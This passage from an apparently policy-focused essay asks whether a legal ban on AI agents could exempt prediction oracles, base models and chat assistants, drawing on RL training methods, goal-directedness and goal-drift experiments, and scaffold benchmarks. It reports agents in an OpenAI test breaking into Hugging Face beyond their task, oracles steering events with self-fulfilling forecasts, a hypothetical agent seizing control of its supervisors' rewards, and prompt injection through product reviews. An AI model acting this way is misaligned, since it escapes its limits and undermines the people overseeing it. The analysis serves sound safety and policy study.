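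The method also requires care from operators. If they ask whether a medical treatment works and the software hides the answer, they must still test the treatment, or there will be no outcome to score the answer against. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict what happens after people read the second one's answer.

Heitzig thinks the counterfactual question is the wrong one. The founder will read the answer, so a forecast for a world in which she never reads it may be of little use to her. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking the estimator about many hypothetical answers instead, for example how likely success would be if its answer were 0.1, then if it were 0.2. They acknowledge that ensuring these estimates are accurate is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold choose among the self-fulfilling answers by written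 criteria that auditors can inspect. The scaffold would still be making a choice, but people could see who wrote the criteria. These might, for example, favour the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm.

Heitzig wants to remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities that meets two conditions. First, if readers narrow the set down to any part of it and act on that part, the resulting probability must still lie in the set. Second, every probability in the set must be one that would result from readers acting on some part of it. Several sets may meet these conditions, and the oracle reports the smallest. Heitzig proves that a smallest one always exists.

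The calculation is simplest if the oracle may report only an unbroken range and an uncertain answer doesn't itself unsettle anyone. Suppose the startup has a 0.4 chance of success if the oracle says nothing. Under Heitzig's formula for how people react, announcing 0.4 would lower the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and announcing 0.23 to 0.17. Repeating this brings the chance closer and closer to 0.1, so the oracle reports the range from 0.1 to 0.4. If a founder acts on any number in that range, her real chance will also be within it.

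The optimistic answers, 0.8 and 0.9, are missing from this range because the sequence never reaches them from 0.4. Heitzig offers another rule that includes every number that would come true if the oracle gave it alone as its answer. In his version of the example, where ambiguity does affect the founder, this rule gives everything from 0.1 to 0.9, which is of little use to her. The designers have to choose between the rules, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", but they do so once, in advance and in public, so the oracle has no discretion over any particular startup. That is a considerable improvement for a law that tries to separate predictors from agents.

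### Planning in order to answer

The most difficult objection is that an oracle may need to plan to answer hard questions. *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, summarises an informal version of this argument. For any question there are many possible beliefs and few correct ones, so an oracle needs a method for selecting the correct ones, and the argument holds that such a method is a process with a goal.

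As it stands, this argument implies that a pocket calculator is goal-directed, since it selects the correct sum from many incorrect ones. The argument is stronger for questions that take a lot of work. To find a new drug, a researcher decides what to read, which calculations to run and when to abandon an idea. A system that did this well would be choosing actions for their expected results, even if most of the actions were only steps in a computation.

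Bengio and colleagues, who designed Scientist AI, accept part of this. Its generator searches for useful arguments, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes another component that proposes scientific experiments, favouring those expected to reduce uncertainty the most. People would carry out or simulate the experiments after a guardrail had checked them. The designers would also allow searches and database lookups controlled by the scaffold. If a learned component selects the tool calls, its success must be measured by whether the answer becomes more accurate, not by any effect on the world.

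So planning is allowed if its purpose is to produce a better answer. This distinction is reasonable but not a complete defence, because a system could also improve its answer by acting in the world. More computing power or access to private databases would help with most hard questions. A goal of accuracy won't stop a system from pursuing these, so the restriction on tools has to. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that asking the system for plans of action could bring back the risks of an agent, even without a reward.

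Training might also produce a hidden planner by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because a predictor would need to underestimate harm in a coordinated way over many questions, and nothing in the training favours that pattern. Their main theorem says that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Among predictors with random weights and a similar training score, *R* is the largest share that would be dangerous. *C* is the greatest factor by which training could increase that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

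These figures are illustrative. Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* and *R* are plausibly small, but they do not measure them. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors would be less rare if the errors that cause harm had little effect on the training score. Their theorem does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of any agent that someone builds around the predictor. It supports the claim that a neutral predictor could exist, but a regulator could not use it to certify a product.

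### The competitive advantage of agents

Companies may not be content with non-agentic systems, even if such systems are possible. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued this in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A person has to read a tool's advice and act on it, and that delay is a serious handicap in areas such as financial trading. Gwern also argued that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because a system that learns to choose actions can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time.

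Bengio and colleagues answer that a predictor inside an audited scaffold can still gather information, so a company could get many of an agent's benefits without putting goals in the learned weights. They leave the design of such an agent for later work. It would probably be slower than an agent without a guardrail, because it would need a forecast of harm before each risky step.

Gwern's argument helps to predict how long a ban would last, but not to decide whether a given system is an agent. If agents earn more, each company has a reason to break the rule or move to a country without one, and the companies that comply lose business. A government would then need strict enforcement and probably agreements with other governments.

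Competition makes some definitions riskier to adopt than others. If developers can turn a lawful oracle into a more profitable product by adding a few tools behind the scenes, many will, and a law based only on what the customer sees will not stop them.

### Agentic oracles

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) describes systems of this kind. The paper is about computing costs, not law, but its definition shows why the word "oracle" is a poor basis for an exemption. An agentic oracle receives a question and returns an answer, like any other oracle. Before answering, it may divide the question into parts, call other models, use tools, judge its intermediate results, revise its plan and repeat. It may also keep information from one question to the next.

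For example, a shipping company might ask a forecasting oracle for the probability that a port will reopen by June. An ordinary oracle runs its model once and returns 0.72. An agentic one might search the news, write a simulation of the repairs, run it, find and correct a mistake, and then return the same number to the customer.

Wang divides the cost into a part the customer can see, for the question and the answer, and a hidden part for the work in between. Two questions of the same length can have very different hidden costs if one needs a quick lookup and the other a long search. The supplier's bill may be the only outward sign of the difference. A regulator could treat unusually high bills as a reason to inspect a service, but a large model that did a lot of reasoning without tools would also be expensive.

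Wang counts an oracle as agentic if it can direct its own work towards a goal or if it has even read-only access to an environment, such as a collection of files or a database. An oracle that follows a fixed routine, such as retrieving documents and then writing an answer, is not agentic in his sense. A legislature worried about losing control would care most about whether an oracle has permission to make changes. Wang analyses the risk that an oracle takes an irreversible step that puts its goal out of reach, and one of his examples of an action is deleting a file.

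Whether an agentic oracle fits the 2012 definition of an oracle depends on what counts as acting in the world. If it changes files, it does more than answer questions, so it does not fit. If it only reads them, it arguably fits. A customer who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the system changes files or just reads them.

The agents in OpenAI's July 2026 test are an extreme example. Each only had to return a flag, so someone who looked only at the required output could have taken them for question-answering systems. The break-in at Hugging Face happened while the agents were looking for the flag.

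### Choosing what to regulate

A rule that exempts non-agents could be based on the output channel, the training objective or the internal process. Developers could build the forecasting oracle in several ways, and the choice of rule determines which versions would be legal:

| Version of the forecasting oracle | Rule based on the output channel | Rule based on the training objective | Rule based on the internal process |
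|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on fixed records, answers directly | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Rewarded for how its published forecasts turn out, answers directly | Exempt | Banned | Exempt |
| Trained on fixed records, plans and uses tools before it answers | Exempt | Exempt | Banned |

The output channel is the easiest to check, but a rule based on it would exempt all three versions. It would permit an oracle that has learned to publish self-fulfilling forecasts and one that breaks into a server to find the answer. Limits on output are still a useful extra precaution, since a percentage can do less harm than a page of advice.

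A rule based on the training objective directly addresses the reason to think a predictor has no goals. Inspectors could check compliance from the training records, as they could for long-term planners. But they would miss an oracle whose scaffold made it an agent if its predictor had an acceptable training history.

The internal process matters in that case. Inspectors can read a scaffold's code and its record of tool calls, but the difficulties with probes show that they can't reliably find a plan inside the weights. A ban on all internal planning would also cover a program that tries several ways of solving an equation, which almost no one fears.

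The best exemption would therefore require the developer to train the predictor without rewarding it for the effects of its answers, and would bar the software around it from changing anything outside the system before it answered. The forecasting oracle that answers directly from fixed records would qualify. The version with tools would qualify only if its tools did nothing except read and calculate. They would preferably read stored copies of documents, because even a connection meant for installing packages let OpenAI's agents escape. Using stored copies would make the forecasts less up to date.

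These conditions describe a reasonably stable class of systems, but it is narrower than the word "oracle" suggests, and a company could take its product out of the class through ordinary business practice. A forecasting company will usually compare several versions of its model on live questions and keep the best one. Bengio and colleagues rule this out because live results may include outcomes that the forecasts influenced, so choosing by those results could favour a model that steers events. They do allow the company to add the outcomes to its data for later training. An inspector would therefore need to know why the company chose one version over the others, as well as what data it used.

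## Whether a language model is already an agent

A base model comes close to the kind of predictor that a ban on agents could exempt. Its developer trains it on fixed records of human writing and never rewards it for what its text causes people to do. But human writing is full of people pursuing goals, and predicting a fraudster's next email requires working out what would get the fraudster paid. Developers also rarely sell base models as they are. They train them further, usually with reinforcement learning (RL), which can change whether the model is an agent in the broad sense of a system that selects actions in pursuit of a goal.

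### The base model and its characters

*Role Architectures*, a 2023 essay by the researcher Eric Drexler, argues that base models have no goals of their own. Training only makes the model better at predicting the next token. The model doesn't choose which documents it reads, so it can't raise its score by steering towards text that is easier to predict, and it has no reason to prefer such text. Drexler concludes that LLMs have disproved the claim that intelligence requires goals.

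The model learns how different kinds of text come about. It learns to write like people of many professions, cultures and moods, and even to reproduce the output of a Linux terminal. The name "simulator" for such a model comes from an essay that Drexler cites. On this view, a language model can produce a character who wants money without wanting money itself, just as a simulation of the weather can contain a hurricane without being one. A closely related account compares the model to an actor. The same weights write the next line for a helpful clerk or for a con man, depending on the text so far. If a goal belonged to the model rather than the character, it should persist when the character changes.

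The opposing argument is that a good enough imitation of an agent is an agent for practical purposes. Someone cheated by a model playing a con man loses the same savings whether the greed belongs to the model or to the character. Drexler accepts this, writing that models can play agents, including deceptive and power-seeking ones, and so effectively become agents themselves. He considers base models the best case for safety in one respect, because they have strong abilities without built-in goals, but the worst case in another, because a few lines of text can elicit almost any goal. Their training text includes many stories in which an AI tries to take over the world.

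These characters usually last only as long as the text the model is working on, remember nothing outside it and don't learn from experience. Drexler admits that a developer can easily remove these limits by adding long-term memory. He also describes a weaker pressure towards goals that works across generations of models. People keep and copy the models whose output appeals to them, much as farmers spread the crops people want, including harmful ones such as tobacco. This could favour models that influence people even if no model plans to do so.

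Both sides agree about what a base model does but disagree about whose goal its output reflects. This disagreement matters for a ban on building agents because the developer of a base model has not built any particular character, and the user who writes the opening text does most to create one.

### Cohen's exemption for imitators

Michael Cohen, who proposed the ban on long-term planning agents, would exempt base models for a different reason. He said in the September 2024 Center for AI Policy interview that regulators could exempt systems that are "basically like pure human imitations". His argument is about how competently these systems act and doesn't depend on whether the characters have goals. An imitator may need abilities well beyond a human's to predict exactly how a person would continue an essay, but the resulting essay is no better than the person would have written. As an imitator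 improves, it resembles people more closely, so its actions remain about as competent as theirs.

Cohen applied the same reasoning to a plan by OpenAI's former superalignment team, in which weaker AI systems would supervise stronger ones in a chain. He expected the plan to fail with RL agents, because the strongest agent could seize control of the rewards and give every supervisor the maximum, leaving them no reason to object. He thought a chain of imitators would instead amount to an organisation of humans, and he favoured building it.

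But organisations can do things that no single person can. A company that owns a model can run a million copies of it day and night, so a limit on the competence of each copy does not limit what they achieve together. Cohen could answer that imitated employees would have human scruples as well as human skills, but this is reassuring only if the user asks the model to imitate scrupulous people.

Selecting among outputs also weakens the exemption. Suppose an imitator writes a working cyberattack in one attempt out of 100, as a moderately skilled person might. If a program asks for 300 attempts and tests each one, the chance that at least one works is

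1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Each attempt is within human ability, but the whole system succeeds far more reliably than the person it imitates. The exemption is therefore more convincing for a base model that produces one answer at a time than for all the ways people might use it.

To make a chat assistant, developers usually add RL from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and its ratings serve as the reward. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that chatbots trained in this way are technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". He said that the RL algorithms were not that good and that the models owed their strength to imitating human text. This was a fair description of most chatbots at the time, but six days after he recorded the interview, OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model.

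### Abilities that imitation leaves unused

Cohen conceded in the same interview that someone might retrain an imitator towards another objective and unlock abilities that imitation had left unused, which could make it superhuman at some task. He wasn't sure how easy this would be. This is a serious problem for his exemption, and it follows from his own argument. If an imitator has more ability than it uses, anyone who can retrain it can use the surplus. The surplus is also largest in the best imitators, so the models that most clearly deserve the exemption may be the most dangerous to retrain.

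Later developments suggest that retraining can greatly improve a model. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its models improved only through post-training (all training after the first stage) and more reinforcement learning. This claim comes from SemiAnalysis, not from OpenAI. If it is right, Cohen's rule would have exempted a base model that needed only further training to become GPT-5.

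Cursor, which makes a popular code editor, describes the same approach in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026). It built its Composer 1.5 coding model by scaling up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model as the previous version. The improvement was greatest on difficult tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or mainly makes it produce solutions it could already find more often. To test this, researchers can let a model try each problem several times and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If RL only makes existing solutions more frequent, the average score should rise while this "best-of-K" score stays roughly flat. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that both scores rose throughout training, and suggests that the model learned to solve problems it previously couldn't. However, this is one company's result on its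 own tasks, and the best-of-K score would also rise if RL only made extremely rare solutions less rare.

Which view is right hardly matters for the exemption, because RL can enable a model to do things that an imitator almost never could, even without teaching it any new actions. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and an imitator chooses correctly at each step 90% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts, since 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027. If RL raises the model's accuracy at each step to 99.9%, it will finish about 90% of the time.

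### Training on long tasks with checkable results

RL now often trains models on whole jobs instead of single replies. The Chinese company DeepSeek gives a detailed account in its report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek (2025), and Cursor describes a similar method for Composer 2. The main steps are:

1. The training software picks a task and prepares an environment for it. In Cursor's case, this is a collection of code in an isolated container, with a request such as a bug report.
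2. The model attempts the task one action at a time and receives each result before choosing the next action.
3. The software has the model attempt the same task several times from the beginning, which produces a group of different attempts.
4. A grader scores the outcome of each attempt. DeepSeek uses fixed rules for reasoning and agent tasks. Cursor rewards code for being correct, concise and consistent with good engineering practice.
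5. The software compares each score with the average for the group.
6. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

In mathematical terms, the model chooses its action at step *i* by sampling from

π(a_i | x, a_1, y_1, …, a_(i−1), y_(i−1)),

where *x* is the task, each *a* is an earlier action and each *y* is the result of that action. For attempt *j*, the comparison in step 5 is

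A_j = R_j − mean(R),

where R_j is the attempt's score. If one of four attempts passes the tests and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets +0.75 and each of the others gets −0.25. The software applies that number to every action in the attempt, including early ones that only helped much later.

Cursor extends this to tasks that produce more text than the model can take in at once. Its longer tasks can involve hundreds of tool calls. When space runs out, the model writes a summary and continues from it, several times if necessary. The final score applies to the summaries too. A summary that omits an important fact tends to lead to a failed attempt, so training makes such summaries less likely. The model therefore learns to write summaries that will be useful many steps later.

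With this training, the premise that a model's actions stay about as competent as a human's no longer holds. The grader scores whether the code works and how good it is, not whether a programmer would have done the same, so a method that no human has used can earn full marks. Cursor saw its model develop odd habits, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes added new rewards to correct them.

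Some formulas for RL discourage a model from departing from its earlier behaviour. DeepSeek subtracts a penalty from the objective when the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, and a large penalty forces the new model to stay close to the reference model. But DeepSeek found that a weak penalty, or none, can give better results in fields such as mathematics, so developers have a commercial reason to weaken or remove it.

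Models can now also learn by imitating other models. DeepSeek used large amounts of RL to train specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks. It then used the specialists to generate training examples for the final model, and models that learned from these examples performed only slightly worse than the specialists. A company could therefore train a product entirely by imitation and still give it nearly all the skill that another model had gained through RL. Cohen's wording avoids this loophole because he would exempt imitations of humans, but an inspector would have to check whether humans or models produced the training data.

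### How much of training is now RL

Developers publish little about how they divide their computing power between the stages of training, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have given a figure. DeepSeek says post-training V3.2 used more than 10% as much computing power as pre-training, the first stage. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) measures the energy its authors used to build their own language models. Reinforcement learning took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of all their computing, excluding offline data generation.

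The share can be much higher for coding models. Cursor says post-training took more computing power than pre-training for Composer 1.5. It puts the share at 85% for the later Composer 2.5, although this figure combines RL with other additional training. Cursor built that model on another company's base model, so it could concentrate its own computing power on the later stages.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates the most efficient share of a fixed training budget to use for RL in small models. That share rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. This suggests that the RL share should grow with model size, but the results can't show what is best for the largest models, such as the base model for Composer 2, which has about a trillion weights.

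These figures make it hard to call current reasoning models near-pure imitators. But they are a poor basis for a legal cut-off, because a developer could reduce the RL share by doing more pre-training, which would leave the model just as good at pursuing goals.

### Experiments on goal-directedness

Training records show what a developer rewarded, but not how the finished model behaves. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models make full use of their abilities when somebody gives them a goal. This differs from measuring success, because a weak model may try as hard as it can and still fail. Their score is

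(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, and full use of the model's ability to measure blocks would give 17 cm. If the model reaches 16.5 cm, its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the models could measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. To test measurement alone, Everitt and colleagues also asked each model to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall the model's towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task. Other tasks required the model to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, sometimes while the environment randomly changed a fifth of its actions and interrupted it with passages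 from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. They all measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements, then measured each block once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as its abilities allowed.

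The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a falling tower. The surrounding program and the instructions were the same for every model, so the differences probably came from the weights. This is evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model.

The study is weaker evidence that LLMs lack goals. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to give short answers or finish quickly, and a model with such a goal would have a reason to stop measuring. They also left reasoning models out of the results, because these often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The results therefore don't cover the models that have had the most RL on long tasks. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test of July 2026 kept trying after their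 task had proved impossible, rather than giving up after one measurement.

Arghal and colleagues tested an LLM agent that navigates a grid. They found that it coped well with changes that left the task equally difficult and with goals that required intermediate steps. But irrelevant cues that looked like goals could distract it, as one would expect if a model's goal depends partly on the text it is given.

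### Experiments on goal drift

An agent also needs to keep its goal long enough to achieve it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with tools for buying and selling shares. The system prompt (the developer's opening instruction) told the model either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The model then received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget invested in companies that suited the assigned goal. A model that invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2.

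With a simple instruction to maximise profit, scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With an instruction to minimise emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Strengthening the instruction by telling the model that this was its only goal greatly reduced the drift.

The models had more trouble changing goals at the right time. In another experiment, their instructions were to pursue profit at first, as a means to an end, and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, although it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

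Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the record of earlier rounds. When they replaced it with one token repeated to the same length, the models drifted much less, so length was probably not the main cause. When they replaced the model's own past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The researchers suspect that the models were continuing the pattern of behaviour in the text, but they describe this evidence as only suggestive. It fits the simulator account well, since a character who has chased profit for 30 rounds will plausibly continue.

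In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, the models showed essentially no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But several drifted when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Reasoning models resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A similar experiment in a simulated hospital emergency room suggested that the size of the effect depends heavily on the setting.

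Menon and colleagues also changed a model's instruction from profit to emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. The failure to switch could be a stubborn commitment to profit or a habit of continuing the text. The trading record would look the same either way, but the implications for a ban are opposite, because the first would make the model more of an agent and the second less of one.

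Both studies tested systems rather than models alone, because the models had tools and a program that carried out their trades. The goal came from the instruction and the earlier text, since a model with the same weights could pursue profit in one run and lower emissions in another. The model determined how well the system kept to that goal. Newer models keep to their goals better, which makes them more useful as agents, but Menon and colleagues warn that a model that resists drifting from its goal may also be harder for people to correct. None of these experiments tested whether a model would pursue a goal without an instruction.

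### Three verdicts

A **base model** is not an agent in its own right, because no goal stays with it when the text changes. This conclusion is based on how developers train base models, since the experiments all used models with further training. Cohen's exemption fits a base model that learned from human writing, but it should end once a developer retrains the model to achieve results. The exemption also fits less well as training data include more text written by RL-trained models, such as thousands of records of coding agents at work, because the model is then no longer trained to imitate only humans.

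A **chat assistant** is a borderline case. If its developer used only human feedback on single replies, it is at most a weak agent whose goal is to write a reply that people will like, and it has little reason to plan beyond that reply. An exemption limited to pure imitators would not cover it, but one that extended to near-pure imitators could. Users can't tell from the chat window whether an assistant was trained this way. DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage of RL, and V3.2 can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first. An assistant that answers immediately may therefore have the same weights as a capable coding agent, so a regulator should classify it by its training.

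The **reasoning model without tools** is the strongest candidate for being an agent already. RL has taught it to choose each step for its contribution to a final result, and it can apply that skill to whatever goal a user types. If writing counts as acting, it meets the broad definition of an agent while it works on a task. It may still fall outside the proposed ban on long-term planning agents if its training tasks lasted only hours. But it is clearly not a near-pure imitator of humans. Any case for exempting it from a ban on agents has to rely on its lack of tools, and its developer or a customer may be able to add them.

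## What it takes to turn a language model into an agent

A short program can turn a reasoning model without tools into a coding agent, and can even make an agent out of a system that has no goals. The simplest example of such a system is a pure predictor.

### A predictor and three lines of code

Suppose a factory needs a spare part by Friday. A forecasting oracle gives the chance that the part will arrive in time as 0.20 by sea, 0.55 by rail and 0.70 by air. That is all the oracle does, but a programmer can build on it:

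```
options = [sea, rail, air]
best = the option with the highest predictor("part arrives by Friday", option)
place_order(best)
```

The program orders air freight. It picks the action *a* for which P(G | a) is highest, where *G* is the goal. The oracle and the code together select an action in pursuit of a goal, so they are an agent in the broad sense. The goal is in the code, and the oracle has no preference about when the part arrives. If a saboteur changes the goal to "part does not arrive by Friday", the same oracle gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.30, and the program sends the part by sea.

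Many recommender systems already work like this. A model predicts how likely a user is to watch each video, and ordinary code displays the one with the highest probability.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi et al., 2025) describes a shopping agent that uses a language model in a similar way. One model reads customer reviews and may return only two whole numbers for each, rating how strongly the review supports the product and how relevant it is. Another component uses the numbers to decide what to click. This is meant to stop a malicious review from giving the agent instructions, since a number can't contain a command. The model that reads the reviews doesn't control the agent's actions, but the system as a whole still acts as a shopping agent.

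The construction needs an oracle that predicts what would happen if the program took each action, and past records can be misleading about this. If companies mostly use air freight for orders that are already late, air shipments in the records will often miss their deadlines. An oracle that only reproduced this pattern would make the program choose a slower route.

Longer plans are also a problem because there are so many of them. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans. Asking the oracle about all of them would take about 116 days at a thousand questions a second. A language model avoids most of this work because it can suggest a sensible next action directly.

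### The loop around a language model

The scaffold for a coding agent needs only a few more lines than the freight program:

```
history = instructions + task
repeat at most 100 times:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains "TASK COMPLETE": stop
    command = the command written in reply
    result = run(command)
    history = history + reply + result
```

Only the line that runs the command affects anything outside the program.

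*ReAct* (2022) popularised this loop for language models. It adds language to the set of possible actions, so writing down a thought counts as an action. The thought changes nothing in the environment, but the model can read it before its next action. People wrote a few worked examples with their thoughts typed above their actions, and the model imitated the pattern without further training.

*ReAct* attributed its results to combining reasoning with acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes this. In tests that included AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the models succeeded mainly because the worked examples closely resembled the tasks, and small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, affected performance. If this is right, early models needed a person to show them nearly the whole solution. AutoGPT,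 an open-source program from 2023, popularized the loop by having GPT-4 break a user's goal into smaller tasks and work through them, but it often got stuck.

A current example of a minimal agent is *mini-swe-agent*, from the Princeton and Stanford researchers behind the SWE-bench coding tests. Its core is about 100 lines of Python. Its only tool is a command line, it adds each result to the end of the history, and it works with practically any model. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) puts the whole program, including supporting code, at about 9,000 lines. But a user can install all of it with one command.

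With a strong model, mini-swe-agent solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Willison reports a top score of 76.8%, with Claude Opus 4.5. These scores need caution, because OpenAI stopped reporting results on this benchmark in February 2026 for two reasons, given in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, all of which models often failed, had tests that rejected correct solutions. All the frontier models it checked could also reproduce the original fix or other details for some problems, which means they had seen those problems in training.

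The developers of mini-swe-agent put a lot of work into special tools and interfaces for an earlier scaffold, SWE-agent, but now say that more capable models don't need much of this. Even in 2024, it was doubtful how much the more elaborate scaffolds added. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) compared complex coding agents with a program that asked the model again, up to five times, if its code failed the example tests, and made the answers slightly more random on each attempt. On 164 short programming problems, the simple program was about as accurate as the best complex agent, and one of the complex agents cost more than 50 times as much to run.

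### Strong and weak models in the same scaffold

If the scaffold stays the same, differences in results come mostly from the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in mini-swe-agent on 642 programming tasks, which engineers had checked for the kinds of flaws that spoiled the older benchmark. Its hard subset contains 51 tasks that several families of models had failed.

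| Model in mini-swe-agent | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 84.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |

The strongest of the five models beats the weakest by ten points on the full set, where most tasks are now easy for all of them, and by 35 points on the hard tasks. Weaker models fall further behind. When the SWE-bench team ran three sizes of GPT-5 in mini-swe-agent on the older benchmark, GPT-5-mini scored about five points below the full model, and GPT-5-nano scored roughly half as high as the full model.

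Dan and colleagues also tried GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in two scaffolds with more tools. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Across all these runs, the choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The task explained 32%, and most of the rest was variation from one run to the next. The scaffold made more difference to token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in one of the other scaffolds.

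Commercial scaffolds may not do much better than simple ones. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products with METR's own scaffolds by the length of task a model could complete. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a basic ReAct loop in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that companies design these products for users who check in on the work, whereas its tests ran unattended. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found something similar for investment-banking tasks, where the choice among three scaffolds affected quality modestly but running time substantially.

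There is also strong evidence that an agent's performance depends heavily on its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in HAL's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% in the same two scaffolds. According to the paper, though, the public data don't show which parts of a scaffold cause such differences.

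Older models may depend more on the scaffold. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while those of the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The survey concludes that a well-designed interface matters more than the number of features. All this fits the view that a scaffold can't add much skill to a model but can easily prevent it from using the skill it has.

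### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is the clearest example of how much a scaffold can limit a model's performance. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% in one test harness (the scaffold that a tester uses) and 99.9% in another.

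The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It shows the model the game and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses the history when a game runs long.

The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so comparing them slightly exaggerates the effect of the harness. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the weaker harness and 98.6% with the better one. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7% respectively. The run at maximum reasoning cost about $17,000 with the better harness and about $26,000 with the weaker one.

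OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

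These two settings gave Sol only a memory of what it had done, and no new tools. OpenAI trains its models with such a memory and runs them with it in its own products. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

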